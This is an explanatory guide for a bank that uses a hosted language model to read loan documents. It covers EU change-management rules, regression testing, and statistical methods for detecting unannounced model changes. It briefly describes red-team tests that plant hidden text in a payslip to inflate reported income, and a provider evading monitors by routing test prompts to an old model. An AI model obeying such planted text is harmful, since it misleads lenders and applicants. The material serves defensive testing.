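An audit can confirm which model the cloud platform ran last spring, but the bank also needs to know whether the next version will read payslips correctly. Providers' published test scores rarely cover that, so the bank has to test the new version on its own documents before it switches. EU law sets rules for how the bank organises this testing.

### What the change-management rules require

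Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 adds detail to DORA's rules on managing ICT risk. Article 16(2) requires firms to test and approve every ICT system before they use it and again after maintenance. The more critical the business process, the more testing the firm must do, and the tests must verify that new systems are adequate "to perform as intended". For the loan tool, that means testing whether its figures are correct as well as whether the connection works.

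Article 17(1) lists what a firm's change procedure must contain. Applied to a new model version, the main items look like this:

| Article 17(1) requires | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Independence between the people who approve a change and those who request or implement it | Neither the lending team that wants the new version nor the developers who install it may approve it |
| A record of the purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcomes | Writes down, before testing, which dated version it will test, why, and what results it expects |
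| Controlled testing and quality assurance | Compares the old and new versions on the same loan files |
| Fallback procedures, including for aborting a change | Keeps the old version available and names the person who can switch back |
| Safeguards for emergency changes, and approval afterwards | Runs a short test at once and the full test within a fixed period |
| A check of the effect on security measures | Confirms that its filters and limits on the model's access still work |

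Article 17 covers "all changes" to software and systems and does not limit this to changes the firm makes itself. An alias lets the provider change the model before the bank has planned, tested or approved the change, so a bank probably could not use one for a critical function and still comply with the article. BaFin lists unannounced changes among the difficulties of testing but offers no remedy for them.

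The rules on source code fit a supplied model less well. Article 16(8) requires firms to analyse and test proprietary software before deployment, and to do the same with a supplier's source code "where feasible". A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which no code review can interpret and the provider won't hand over. The bank can review its own instructions and software, but it has to test the model from outside. BaFin describes testing a language model either by examining the probabilities it gives to possible answers or by asking it test questions and having a person or another model judge the replies. Test questions suit the loan tool particularly well because there is a correct answer for every payslip.

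### Building a private test set

The bank starts with 1,000 closed loan files, drawn at random from the past few months so that they resemble the applications it receives. A random draw contains few rare cases, such as foreign payslips, so the bank also collects separate sets of those.

Every file needs a correct answer. The old model produced most of the figures in the bank's loan system, so a test based on them would count that model's mistakes as correct. Instead, two members of staff should read each file without seeing any model's answer, and a third should settle their disagreements. At ten minutes per reading, the first two readers need about 330 hours. The bank can reuse most of the answers for later versions.

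Article 16(5) allows test environments to store production data only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form. Article 16(6) permits exceptions for specific tests and limited periods, with approval and a report to the ICT risk management function. A test set kept for years doesn't fit that exception, so the bank should replace names, addresses and account numbers in the scans but keep the layouts, stamps and crooked angles. It can also change the amounts, as long as gross pay minus deductions still equals net pay.

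The bank can't keep the documents entirely secret, because it sends them to the supplier every time it runs the test. To keep them out of the provider's training data, it can take these precautions:

- It runs tests only through an account that the contractual ban on training covers. Developers sometimes try out a new model in a free web console, where different terms may apply.
- It keeps the correct answers on its own servers and never includes them in a request.
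- It turns off feedback buttons in the test account, and doesn't lend the files to vendors for demonstrations.
- It replaces a quarter of the files every six months.

The replacement files also help the bank notice when older test files have leaked into the training data. Suppose a new version gets 97% of the older files right but only 93% of the recent ones. The older files may have been in its training data, or the recent ones may simply be harder. If the previous version scores about the same on both groups, a difference in difficulty is less likely, and the bank should rely on the score for the recent files.

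### From frozen version to approval

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Freeze the old version. The bank records the model's full name, the instructions, the settings and the code that prepares the scans, and nobody changes them during the test. If someone rewrites the instructions halfway through, the bank can't tell which change caused a different result.
2. Run both versions on the private files. The bank should also run the old version twice, because its answers vary a little anyway. If eight files go from right to wrong between two runs of the same model, the bank should expect some of that when it compares different models.
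3. Read every file whose result flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Several errors may share a cause, such as one employer's layout, and a few may turn out to be mistakes in the answer key.
4. Test serious harms and groups of applicants separately, with their own limits.
5. Run both versions in parallel on live applications. In ten working days the bank receives 2,000 applications. If the versions disagree on 6% of them, staff have 120 files to read. This step shows how the new version copes with current documents and a full day's traffic, but it can't reveal errors that both versions make.
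6. Put the results to someone independent of the project. The approval should name the exact version and list its known weaknesses.
7. Keep a way back. The choice of version should be a setting that staff can change in minutes, and they should practise changing it before the switch. The bank can move a tenth of applications to the new version first and the rest a week later.

If the new version fails, the bank may be able to fix the instructions it gives the model. It should use a different set of files to do this, because developers who adjust the instructions until the tool handles the private files correctly will have fitted it to those files. The repaired tool then goes through the whole test again. Repairing and retesting take time, so the bank needs a long notice period in its contract.

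### Comparing two versions on 1,000 loan files

A file counts as right only if net income, outstanding debts and monthly repayments all match the answer key. This is a strict standard. A model that reads each of six documents correctly 99% of the time gets only about 94% of whole files right. Suppose the bank's test gives these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
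| Old version right | 911 | 31 | 942 |
| Old version wrong | 22 | 36 | 58 |
| Total | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |

The new version breaks 31 answers and repairs 22. Accuracy falls from 94.2% to 93.3%, a net loss of 0.9 percentage points.

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether such a difference could be chance. It uses only the files that flipped:

(31 − 22)² / (31 + 22) = 81 / 53 ≈ 1.53

If the two versions were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time (p ≈ 0.22). Researchers normally call a difference significant only when that figure is below 5%, so the bank has found "no significant difference".

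To accept the new version, the bank needs evidence that any loss of accuracy is small enough to tolerate. A test that finds no difference is not enough, because the bank may have used too few files to detect one. Suppose the bank set a tolerance of 2 percentage points before the test. At 200 applications a day, a loss of that size would mean four more wrong files a day before other checks catch any. The bank now has to work out how large the true loss could plausibly be.

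The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the 0.9-point estimate, is

√(53 − 9²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0073, or 0.73 points.

The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore

0.9 + (1.645 × 0.73) ≈ 2.1 points.

At that level of confidence, the results are compatible with a loss of up to about 2.1 points, which is more than the tolerance, so the new version fails. With 1,200 files and the same rates of broken and repaired answers, the bound would be 1.99 points and the version would just pass.

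The "no significant difference" rule can work badly when the test is small. If the bank tested only 100 files, and the new version broke five and repaired one, accuracy would fall by four points. An exact McNemar test would again give a p-value of about 0.22, so the bank would accept a version that had done four times as much damage. A team in a hurry could therefore improve its chances of approval by testing less. The tolerance rule would reject this version because the upper bound here is about 8 points.

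The significance rule can also reject a good version. Suppose that, among 100,000 files, a new version gets 2,700 wrong that the old version got right, and gets 2,550 right that the old version got wrong. The difference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), but accuracy would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.27 points.

The bank has to choose the number of files in advance. If it keeps adding files and stops as soon as the bound falls below 2 points, it gives an unacceptable version several chances to pass. It should also allow for the risk that an acceptable version fails by chance. If the true loss is 0.9 points, a version tested on 1,200 files has only about an even chance of passing. For an 80% chance, the bank would need about 2,700 files, or roughly 900 hours of reading by the first two readers. A bank that can't spare that time could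 accept a wider tolerance and send more applications to staff, or keep the old version for longer.

The 2-point tolerance applies to whole files. The new version also has to meet the limits for reading net income that the bank set in its plan for adopting new versions.

### Losses that an average hides

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 files come from applicants on parental benefit, whose income appears on a benefit statement instead of a payslip. On these files, the new version makes nine errors that the old version did not make and corrects none of the old version's errors. On the other 940, it makes 22 new errors and corrects 22 old ones.

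Accuracy therefore drops by 15 points for 6% of the applicants and doesn't change for anyone else. Since more women than men receive parental benefit, the bank could also face a discrimination complaint. A new version that did slightly better on ordinary payslips could have the same fault and still pass the overall test.

Nine flips in the same direction would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But a bank that tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm, so it should list the groups before the test and confirm any surprising result on fresh files. Even if the new version had broken none of the 60 files, the true breakage rate could still have been about 5%. The bank would need about 150 files without a breakage to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 2%.

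Some errors do more harm than others. Misreading a salary by €5 will almost never change a decision, but reporting gross pay as net easily can. The bank should recalculate the affordability ratio for each flipped file and count how many applicants cross the 35% limit in each direction. Of the 31 broken files, perhaps six would lead to a wrong approval and two to a wrong rejection. The bank can set a much lower tolerance for errors that cause wrong decisions than for small misreadings.

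Some dangers may not appear in any of the 1,000 files, so the bank has to create examples. It could add hidden text to a payslip telling the model to report a higher income, mix two people's documents in one file, or blur a scan until the only right answer is that it's unreadable. BaFin suggests simulating attacks and stress-testing the system with unusual data or heavy traffic, depending on how critical the system is. It adds that a firm might involve the manufacturer in the tests and obtain evidence that they took place.

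### When a model grades its own successor

For the loan tool, ordinary software can compare the model's figures with the answer key. An assistant that drafts emails is harder to assess because many replies could be good. Banks may be tempted to have a model grade the replies, and the model already in use is the easiest one to choose.

Using the old version to grade the new one can distort the result. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 could often recognise their own writing, and that those better at it more strongly favoured their own answers, even where people rated the alternatives equally good. An old version might therefore mark down a better successor for writing differently. It might also approve a successor that repeats its mistakes, such as counting a Christmas bonus as regular income.

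A model from another provider is a better grader, but it still needs checking. The bank can have staff grade 200 of the same replies without knowing which version wrote them, and use the model's grades only if they agree closely enough with the staff's. The grader should also be a pinned version, because a change in the grader could otherwise look like a change in the model under test.

### How often upgrades break things

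Research on upgrades supports testing every new version, even one that is better overall. In a 2023 study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The loan tool could fail similarly if a new version returned "€2,400 per month" where the bank's software could read only a number.

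In *ReCatcher*, a 2025 study of programming tasks, Abbassi and colleagues found that GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing imports, the lines that load other code a program needs. GPT-4o was generally the stronger model, so a customer who looked only at overall scores would have missed the problem.

Moving to a larger model can also make answers less repeatable. Khatchadourian and Franco tested this on financial tasks in 2025 by sending the same requests 16 times at a temperature of zero. Two small models gave identical answers every time, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs. With only 16 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 36%, and the study compared different models rather than successive versions of one. A bank that saw such a result would have to run each file several times to separate the effect of an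 upgrade from the model's normal variation between runs.

Providers can reduce the number of answers that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues cut this number by up to 40% in a move from Llama 1 to Llama 2 by adding a training step to preserve the old version's correct answers. The bank could ask whether its provider counts these newly wrong answers separately or measures only average performance.

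These studies used models that are now at least a year old, and none of them tested loan documents. The bank can't tell from them whether to expect 31 broken files in 1,000, or three, or 100. The bank's own records of past upgrades will soon be a better guide.

### Emergency updates that become routine

Sometimes the bank can't wait for a full test, for example when the provider has to withdraw a version because of a security flaw, or when the old version starts to fail. Article 17 allows emergency changes, but the bank must have safeguards in place for them, and must document, reassess and approve each one after making it.

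With a short test of 200 files, the bank can still find out within hours whether the new version has stopped reading a common payslip layout. But at the rates in the main example, 200 files could rule out only a loss of more than about 3.6 points, so the short test can't replace the full one. Until the bank completes the full test, it could have staff check the income figure in every approved application.

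Teams could abuse the emergency exception because an emergency change is much quicker than an ordinary one. A team that ignores a retirement notice for 50 days ends up with an urgent problem it could have avoided. The bank should define what counts as an emergency and let someone outside the project decide whether a case qualifies. Each emergency approval should expire, perhaps after ten working days. If the full test isn't finished by then, the bank goes back to the old version or, if that no longer exists, has staff read the documents.

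The board should see how many changes used the emergency route. If four of the last six did, either the supplier gives too little notice or the bank starts testing too late.

### What model-risk rules expect of a bought model

DORA requires the bank to test changes but has no detailed rules for validating a mathematical model. Supervisors in the UK, Canada and the United States have issued such rules on "model risk", the risk of harm from decisions based on a faulty or misused model. These rules apply to an EU bank only through its operations in those countries, but they are a useful guide to validating a model whose method the vendor keeps secret.

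The Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out principles for all models that inform business decisions, including vendors' models, "regardless of technology". It took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, and the PRA, the Bank's supervisory arm, suggests that others may find it useful. As Deloitte's *From principle to practice model risk management takes effect* explains, the PRA accepts that vendors' documents will leave out proprietary information. The bank must still obtain enough information to validate its own use of the model. In *PS6/23*, the policy statement accompanying SS1/23, the PRA merged its expectation for models that recalibrate themselves with the one for model changes in general. According to Andrew Gadsden's *PRA SS1/23 and Third-Party AVMs* (2026), a guide for lenders that buy property-valuation models,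 the PRA updated SS1/23 in April 2026, so banks should check the current text before relying on summaries of the 2023 version.

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, has new rules in *Guideline E-23*, which take effect on 1 May 2027 and cover insurers as well as banks. After firms asked for more help with third-party "black-box" models, OSFI added guidance and reminded them that its general rules on third-party risk also apply. Protiviti's *Strengthening decision-making with OSFI's E-23 Model Risk Management Guideline* says that oversight of a bought model should include the vendor's development environment and the model's architecture, but the provider of a closed GPAI model will probably share little about either. OSFI's advice that firms should set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed is more practical for the bank. For the loan tool, any change in the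 weights could count as a material change.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The principles in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still apply even if a bank does not receive a vendor's code, data or method. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design and development data as far as possible, and comparing its output with real outcomes. Banks normally validate a model before first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank can limit how it uses the model or monitor it more closely.

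The guidance is not enforceable and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI, simple arithmetic and fixed rules. It would therefore cover neither part of the loan tool, because the GPAI model is generative and the affordability formula is simple. A US bank would have to rely on its own governance for the tool. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

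The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for OCC examiners. Its title is the US administration's new term for AI. The framework bases the intensity of controls on what could go wrong rather than on technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The framework does suggest that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks for third-party or continuously updated models.

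None of these supervisors accepts a secret method as a reason to skip validation. The British and American texts put more weight on how the model performs in the bank's own use, which the bank can measure. A banking group with branches in London and New York could use the same paired test in both cities, although only the British principles clearly cover a generative model. In Canada it would also need written criteria for what counts as a material change, which it could take from the triggers listed in its change-notification clause.

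## Detecting changes that nobody announced

The bank's approval of a pinned version holds only while the provider keeps serving that version. The bank cannot check this from the model's name, because the name is only a label that the provider's software puts on each reply. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, logged about 227,000 calls to five providers' models in September and October 2026, and the returned name matched the requested one every time. A customer would see this whether or not the models had changed.

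The providers' promises allow changes. Of the pinned names that Facchini reviewed, Anthropic's came with the firmest promise, but even that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output.

Facchini also tested one pinned model, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in September 2025 and again in September 2026, using the same set of prompts. The model had to decide how much to invest in a start-up, and only the founder's name and university varied. By the second test, the premium for elite universities had fallen by about a fifth, and a preference for French names had disappeared. The nine effects differed significantly as a group (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. Facchini had not logged the returned model name in 2025.

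*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more abrupt change, in which an effect that a pinned GPT-4o version showed in May 2026 was absent from all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but new serving software could produce the same result.

The bank can compare the model's current behaviour with its behaviour on the day it was approved. To do this, it has to collect the reference answers on that day, because it can't get them later.

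### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. For the bank, the procedure would be:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. The researchers used snippets of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. On approval day, collect ten answers to each prompt and store them.
3. Later, collect ten new answers to each prompt with the same settings.
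4. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
5. Calculate the distance: average matches among old answers, plus average matches among new answers, minus twice the average between old and new.
6. Mix all the answers, split them at random into "old" and "new", and recalculate. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the service has changed.

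Suppose two old answers match in 40 positions on average, two new answers in 42, and an old and a new answer in 35. The distance is 40 + 42 − (2 × 35) = 12. If the model had not changed, the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantization. With only the Wikipedia prompts, it also often detected fine-tuning on programming examples, so the prompts don't have to resemble the bank's documents. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and that different serving software could make the same model look like a different one.

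In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test that uses much shorter answers. They repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list, such as letters or colours, and compare its pattern of choices with that of a trusted service. Each check takes 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 in total for the four models they priced. A bank that buys through a cloud platform could use the model provider's own API as the trusted service, although a difference in settings can trigger the alarm even when the model is the same.

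### Tracking log-probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens as well as the chosen token. They give these as logarithms, so −0.50 means a probability of about 61%. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the log-probabilities. They repeat this to get *N* samples from each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they give it the lowest value in that reply. The test statistic is

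S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|

where *n* is the number of different tokens seen and *āᵢ* is token *i*'s average log-probability in each period.

Here is an invented example with two tokens and four requests in each period:

| Token | Old values | Old average | New values | New average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.61, −0.59, −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
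| "It" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.21, −1.21 | −1.20 | −1.00, −1.01, −0.99, −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The statistic is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. To see whether chance could explain this value, the bank pools the eight replies and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 splits, only the real one and the same split with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With more replies there are too many splits to list, so the software tries a random selection of them.

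A 5% threshold is too loose for continuous monitoring. A bank that ran the test every hour would get about 438 false alarms a year from a service that never changed. In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only if the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they would not have flagged the example above.

Researchers compared the method with two older ones on five small open-weight models, each altered in 58 ways, some as slight as a single step of fine-tuning. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the method perfectly separates changed models from unchanged ones.

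| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The uncertainty ranges of the top two scores overlap, so the main reason to choose log-probabilities over algebra questions is that they cost less.

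### Inputs on which the model is nearly undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method for detecting model changes through APIs that return only text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two highest-scoring first tokens are nearly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model normally picks the highest-scoring token every time, but on a border input, rounding and server noise make the answer vary. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model picks the same token every time.

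To set up the monitor, the bank would send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep five that produced more than one answer. It would then send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each answer appears. For every later check, it would send each prompt three times, 15 requests in total, and compare each answer's share with the recorded one.

The measure of difference is half the sum of the absolute changes in those shares. If a prompt used to give "A" and "B" equally often and now always gives "A", the result is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. An unchanged model would, by chance, give three identical answers to such a prompt a quarter of the time. It would do so for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

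On an extended version of the same benchmark, B3IT scored 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, also at temperature zero, scored 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT did almost as well as log-probability tracking without using any probabilities.

### How often services change

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints (each a model as one company serves it) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

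The difference between hosts matters more to the bank than the average. The published counts give about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year for the seven companies that host open-weight models, and roughly 0.3 for Azure, OpenAI and xAI combined. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes, but they were monitored for a combined total of under seven years, so a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year is still plausible. Azure's four endpoints had two suspected changes, one of them on GPT-4o. A bank that gets an OpenAI model through a cloud platform therefore can't rely on the lack of suspected changes at OpenAI's own endpoints.

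Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real, or how many changes the monitor missed. When the researchers asked about some earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Providers have confirmed some of the changes that other studies detected. The B3IT study checked 53 inexpensive endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a change detected in December 2025 at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed when asked that it had switched hardware after a machine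 failed.

In the same project, one open-weight model was completely stable on its developer's own service, while another host's version triggered an alarm on nearly every check. The bank can't use an alarm that sounds every few hours to decide which versions to approve, so it should run its monitor for a few weeks before signing a long contract.

### What the monitors miss

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also restrict requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

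B3IT also doesn't work on every endpoint. It found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, and it failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. Newer Anthropic models reject a temperature of zero, so the standard procedure won't work on them, and the bank would have to compare samples of ordinary answers instead.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation if it were caught would outweigh the benefit. A more likely problem is an honest change that the prompts do not detect. If the platform tightens a filter for documents that contain bank details, for example, the change will not affect a monitoring prompt that is just the letter "x". The bank should therefore add a few artificial payslips with known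 answers to its daily check.

A check for unannounced changes should also record several results rather than one average. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's bias halved while the model's name stayed the same, and that a related component did not change at all.

These methods don't show why the answers changed or whether the change is harmful. Running the model on a new processor might shift its probabilities slightly without changing what it reads from any payslip. The bank's arithmetic check on each payslip is a better indicator of harm. If that check normally stops two applications a day and suddenly stops eleven, the bank has a problem even if the statistical monitor shows no change.

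### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the quality of Claude's answers fell in August and September 2025 without any retraining. From 5 August, the company's software sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

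Updates on 25 and 26 August led to two more faults. One occasionally made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a compiler, a program that translates code for the processors, and could make the model skip the most likely next token.

Anthropic's own tests did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. Anthropic reported on its status page on 12 September that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025) and published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

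If each request had been routed independently, a monitor that sent 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of reaching a faulty server when 0.8% of requests went to one, and a 93% chance when 16% did. But routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached a faulty server was likely to be sent there again. Some customers had repeated trouble, while others and their monitors detected none.

The effect also depended on where customers bought the model. The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, and the other two faults did not affect cloud platforms. A bank on Bedrock that sent one request for each of its 200 daily applications would have encountered the fault about once every three days at the peak. Reports from Anthropic's direct customers would have been a poor guide to the bank's risk.

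### Responding to an alarm

When the bank's monitor raises an alarm, staff first confirm it. They collect fresh samples, check that nobody at the bank has changed the instructions, settings or software, and try a second detection method. If the same model version is available in another region or directly from the provider, they can test that too.

Meanwhile, the bank should contact the provider, and the cloud platform if there is one. It should give the time of the change and examples of affected calls, and ask whether the weights, precision, filters, system prompt, software or hardware have changed. Unlike the researchers who got no details from providers, the bank has a contract to rely on, and an unannounced change may breach its notification clause.

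The bank can **rerun the regression set**, the private loan files it used to approve the version, without waiting for an answer. It compares the results with those from approval day and allows for ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou's 2023 study also found that repeat runs of the same version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. At those rates, 28 to 70 answers in 1,000 files would differ even if the model had not changed.

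How far to restrict use depends on the results. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an AI agent as soon as its provider releases a new version, with no exceptions for the riskiest agents. That is too strict for an unconfirmed statistical alarm, which may be false. Until the results are in, the bank could have staff check income figures, as it would after an emergency update. If the files show serious errors, it should take the model out of the process. It can't switch back to the version it approved, because that is the one that changed, so it needs another approved version, another supplier or people to read the documents. If the changed model passes, the bank approves it again and collects new reference answers.

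Finally, the bank has to decide whether this is a **major incident under DORA**. A harmless change is not, because an incident must damage data or services. For harmful ones, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the criteria. Apart from certain cyberattacks, an incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of six thresholds. Applied to the 300 wrong affordability ratios, they look like this:

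| Criterion | Main threshold | The loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | More than 10% of those who use the service, or more than 100,000 | Not met: 300 of 6,000 applicants, or 5% |
| Duration | Longer than 24 hours, or two hours of downtime for a critical function | Met: the error lasted 30 working days |
| Reputation | Press coverage, repeated complaints, lost clients or a likely breach of regulatory requirements | Probably met: the bank failed to check affordability properly |
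| Costs | More than €100,000 | Met if each case costs €400 to put right, or €120,000 in total |
| Data | Harm to data that affects the bank's business or compliance | Debatable: the model misread the figures, but nobody tampered with them |
| Geography | Effects in two or more member states | Not met if the bank lends only at home |

The bank would probably have to report the error, even though the service never went down. The rules count clients who were "adversely impacted" as well as those who could not use the service (Advisera, *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*).

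Under the rules in Springlex's *Time limits for the initial notification* (2025), the bank must submit its first report within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the test results arrive at 15:00 on the Tuesday and the bank classifies the incident at 17:00, it must notify its supervisor by 21:00. If it notifies at 21:00, the intermediate report is due by 21:00 on Friday. A supervisor might count the 24 hours from the alarm at 07:00 rather than from the test results, so the bank should run the regression set on the day of the alarm.

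## Keeping records that let a past output be traced

Monitoring helps the bank find a fault within days, but a customer may dispute a loan decision much later, after the provider has retired the model that read the payslip and the loan officer has left. By then the bank has only the records it made when it made the decision. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies on accountability for language models and reports that organisations routinely use these models without a traceable record of how an output was produced.

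### Three meanings of traceability

People use "traceability" for three tasks that need very different evidence:

| Task | What it takes | Can the bank do it with a hosted model? | Does EU law require it of the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction: showing what went in, what came out and who acted on it | Records made at the time | Yes, for everything on its own side of the API | Largely, though no rule lists the exact fields |
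| Reproduction: getting the same output again | The same weights, serving software, settings and input | Not reliably, and not at all once the version is gone | No |
| Attribution: tracing a behaviour to particular training data | The weights, the training data and a lot of computing | No | No |

Tracing an answer to the training data that caused it is difficult even with full access to that data. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training data of the institute's open models for passages that match an answer word for word. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. The tool would not help with the loan tool, whose answers are numbers such as 2,400 that appear many times in any large collection of text.

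### What the bank has to log

The duties come from DORA's technical standards in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 (EUR-Lex) and, if the loan tool is high-risk, from the AI Act.

| Rule | What it requires | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/1774, Article 4 | A record of each ICT asset: identifier, location, owner, functions supported, links to other assets, end of supplier support | No fixed period |
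| 2024/1774, Article 8 | Protocols for audit trails and system logs | No fixed period |
| 2024/1774, Article 12 | Logs of access, changes, system operations, capacity and network activity | The bank sets the period, based on the purpose of the log and its risk assessment |
| AI Act, Article 12 | A system that can record relevant events automatically | Over the system's lifetime |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | The system's provider and its deployer each keep the logs under their control | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

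Since BaFin treats a model as a software asset, the bank should give each dated version its own asset record. For a pinned version, supplier support ends on the retirement date. The record's links to other assets let the bank look up every tool that relied on that version.

Article 12 of the DORA standards is one of the safeguards against intrusions and data misuse, so it covers model answers poorly. A bank could argue that it complies by logging that a request was sent at 10:14 and succeeded, without recording the model's answer. That log wouldn't help resolve a dispute about a payslip. The article's technical requirements are still useful for model records. The bank must protect its logs against tampering and deletion, detect when logging fails, and synchronise its clocks with a reliable source. If a provider reports a fault between 14:00 and 15:00, a bank whose clocks are wrong can't tell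 which applicants the fault affected.

The AI Act's logging rules take effect on 2 December 2027, along with its other high-risk rules. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications and help monitor the system in use. The Act sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Still, a log without the model version could hardly help anyone identify a substantial modification, so the version belongs in the log. Paul and Nandy leave open how detailed logs should be for systems whose answers vary from run to run.

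The bank is both provider and deployer of the loan tool, so it would have to keep logs under both the provider's duty in Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) and the deployer's duty in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both duties cover only logs under the bank's control. They don't cover a log on the model provider's servers that records which filter altered a request, and the bank needs a contract term to see it.

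Both articles require financial institutions to keep the logs as part of the documentation they hold under financial services law. The bank therefore doesn't need a separate archive, but it probably still has a duty to keep the logs, because following its sector's governance rules counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty but not this one. It is safer to assume that six months remains the minimum and that the rules for the credit file may require longer.

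### BaFin's advice when the provider holds the data

BaFin recommends fully logging AI decisions, model versions and training data, scaled to the risk and as far as data protection allows. It also suggests recording relevant outputs and API calls for later analysis, and archiving every model version with its parameters so that developers can trace errors and reproduce results. A firm that trains its own model can do all of this.

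With a supplied model, the bank can still log every decision and the version's name and dates, but it has no weights to archive. The nearest substitute is a frozen copy of everything around the model and the reference answers the bank collected on approval day.

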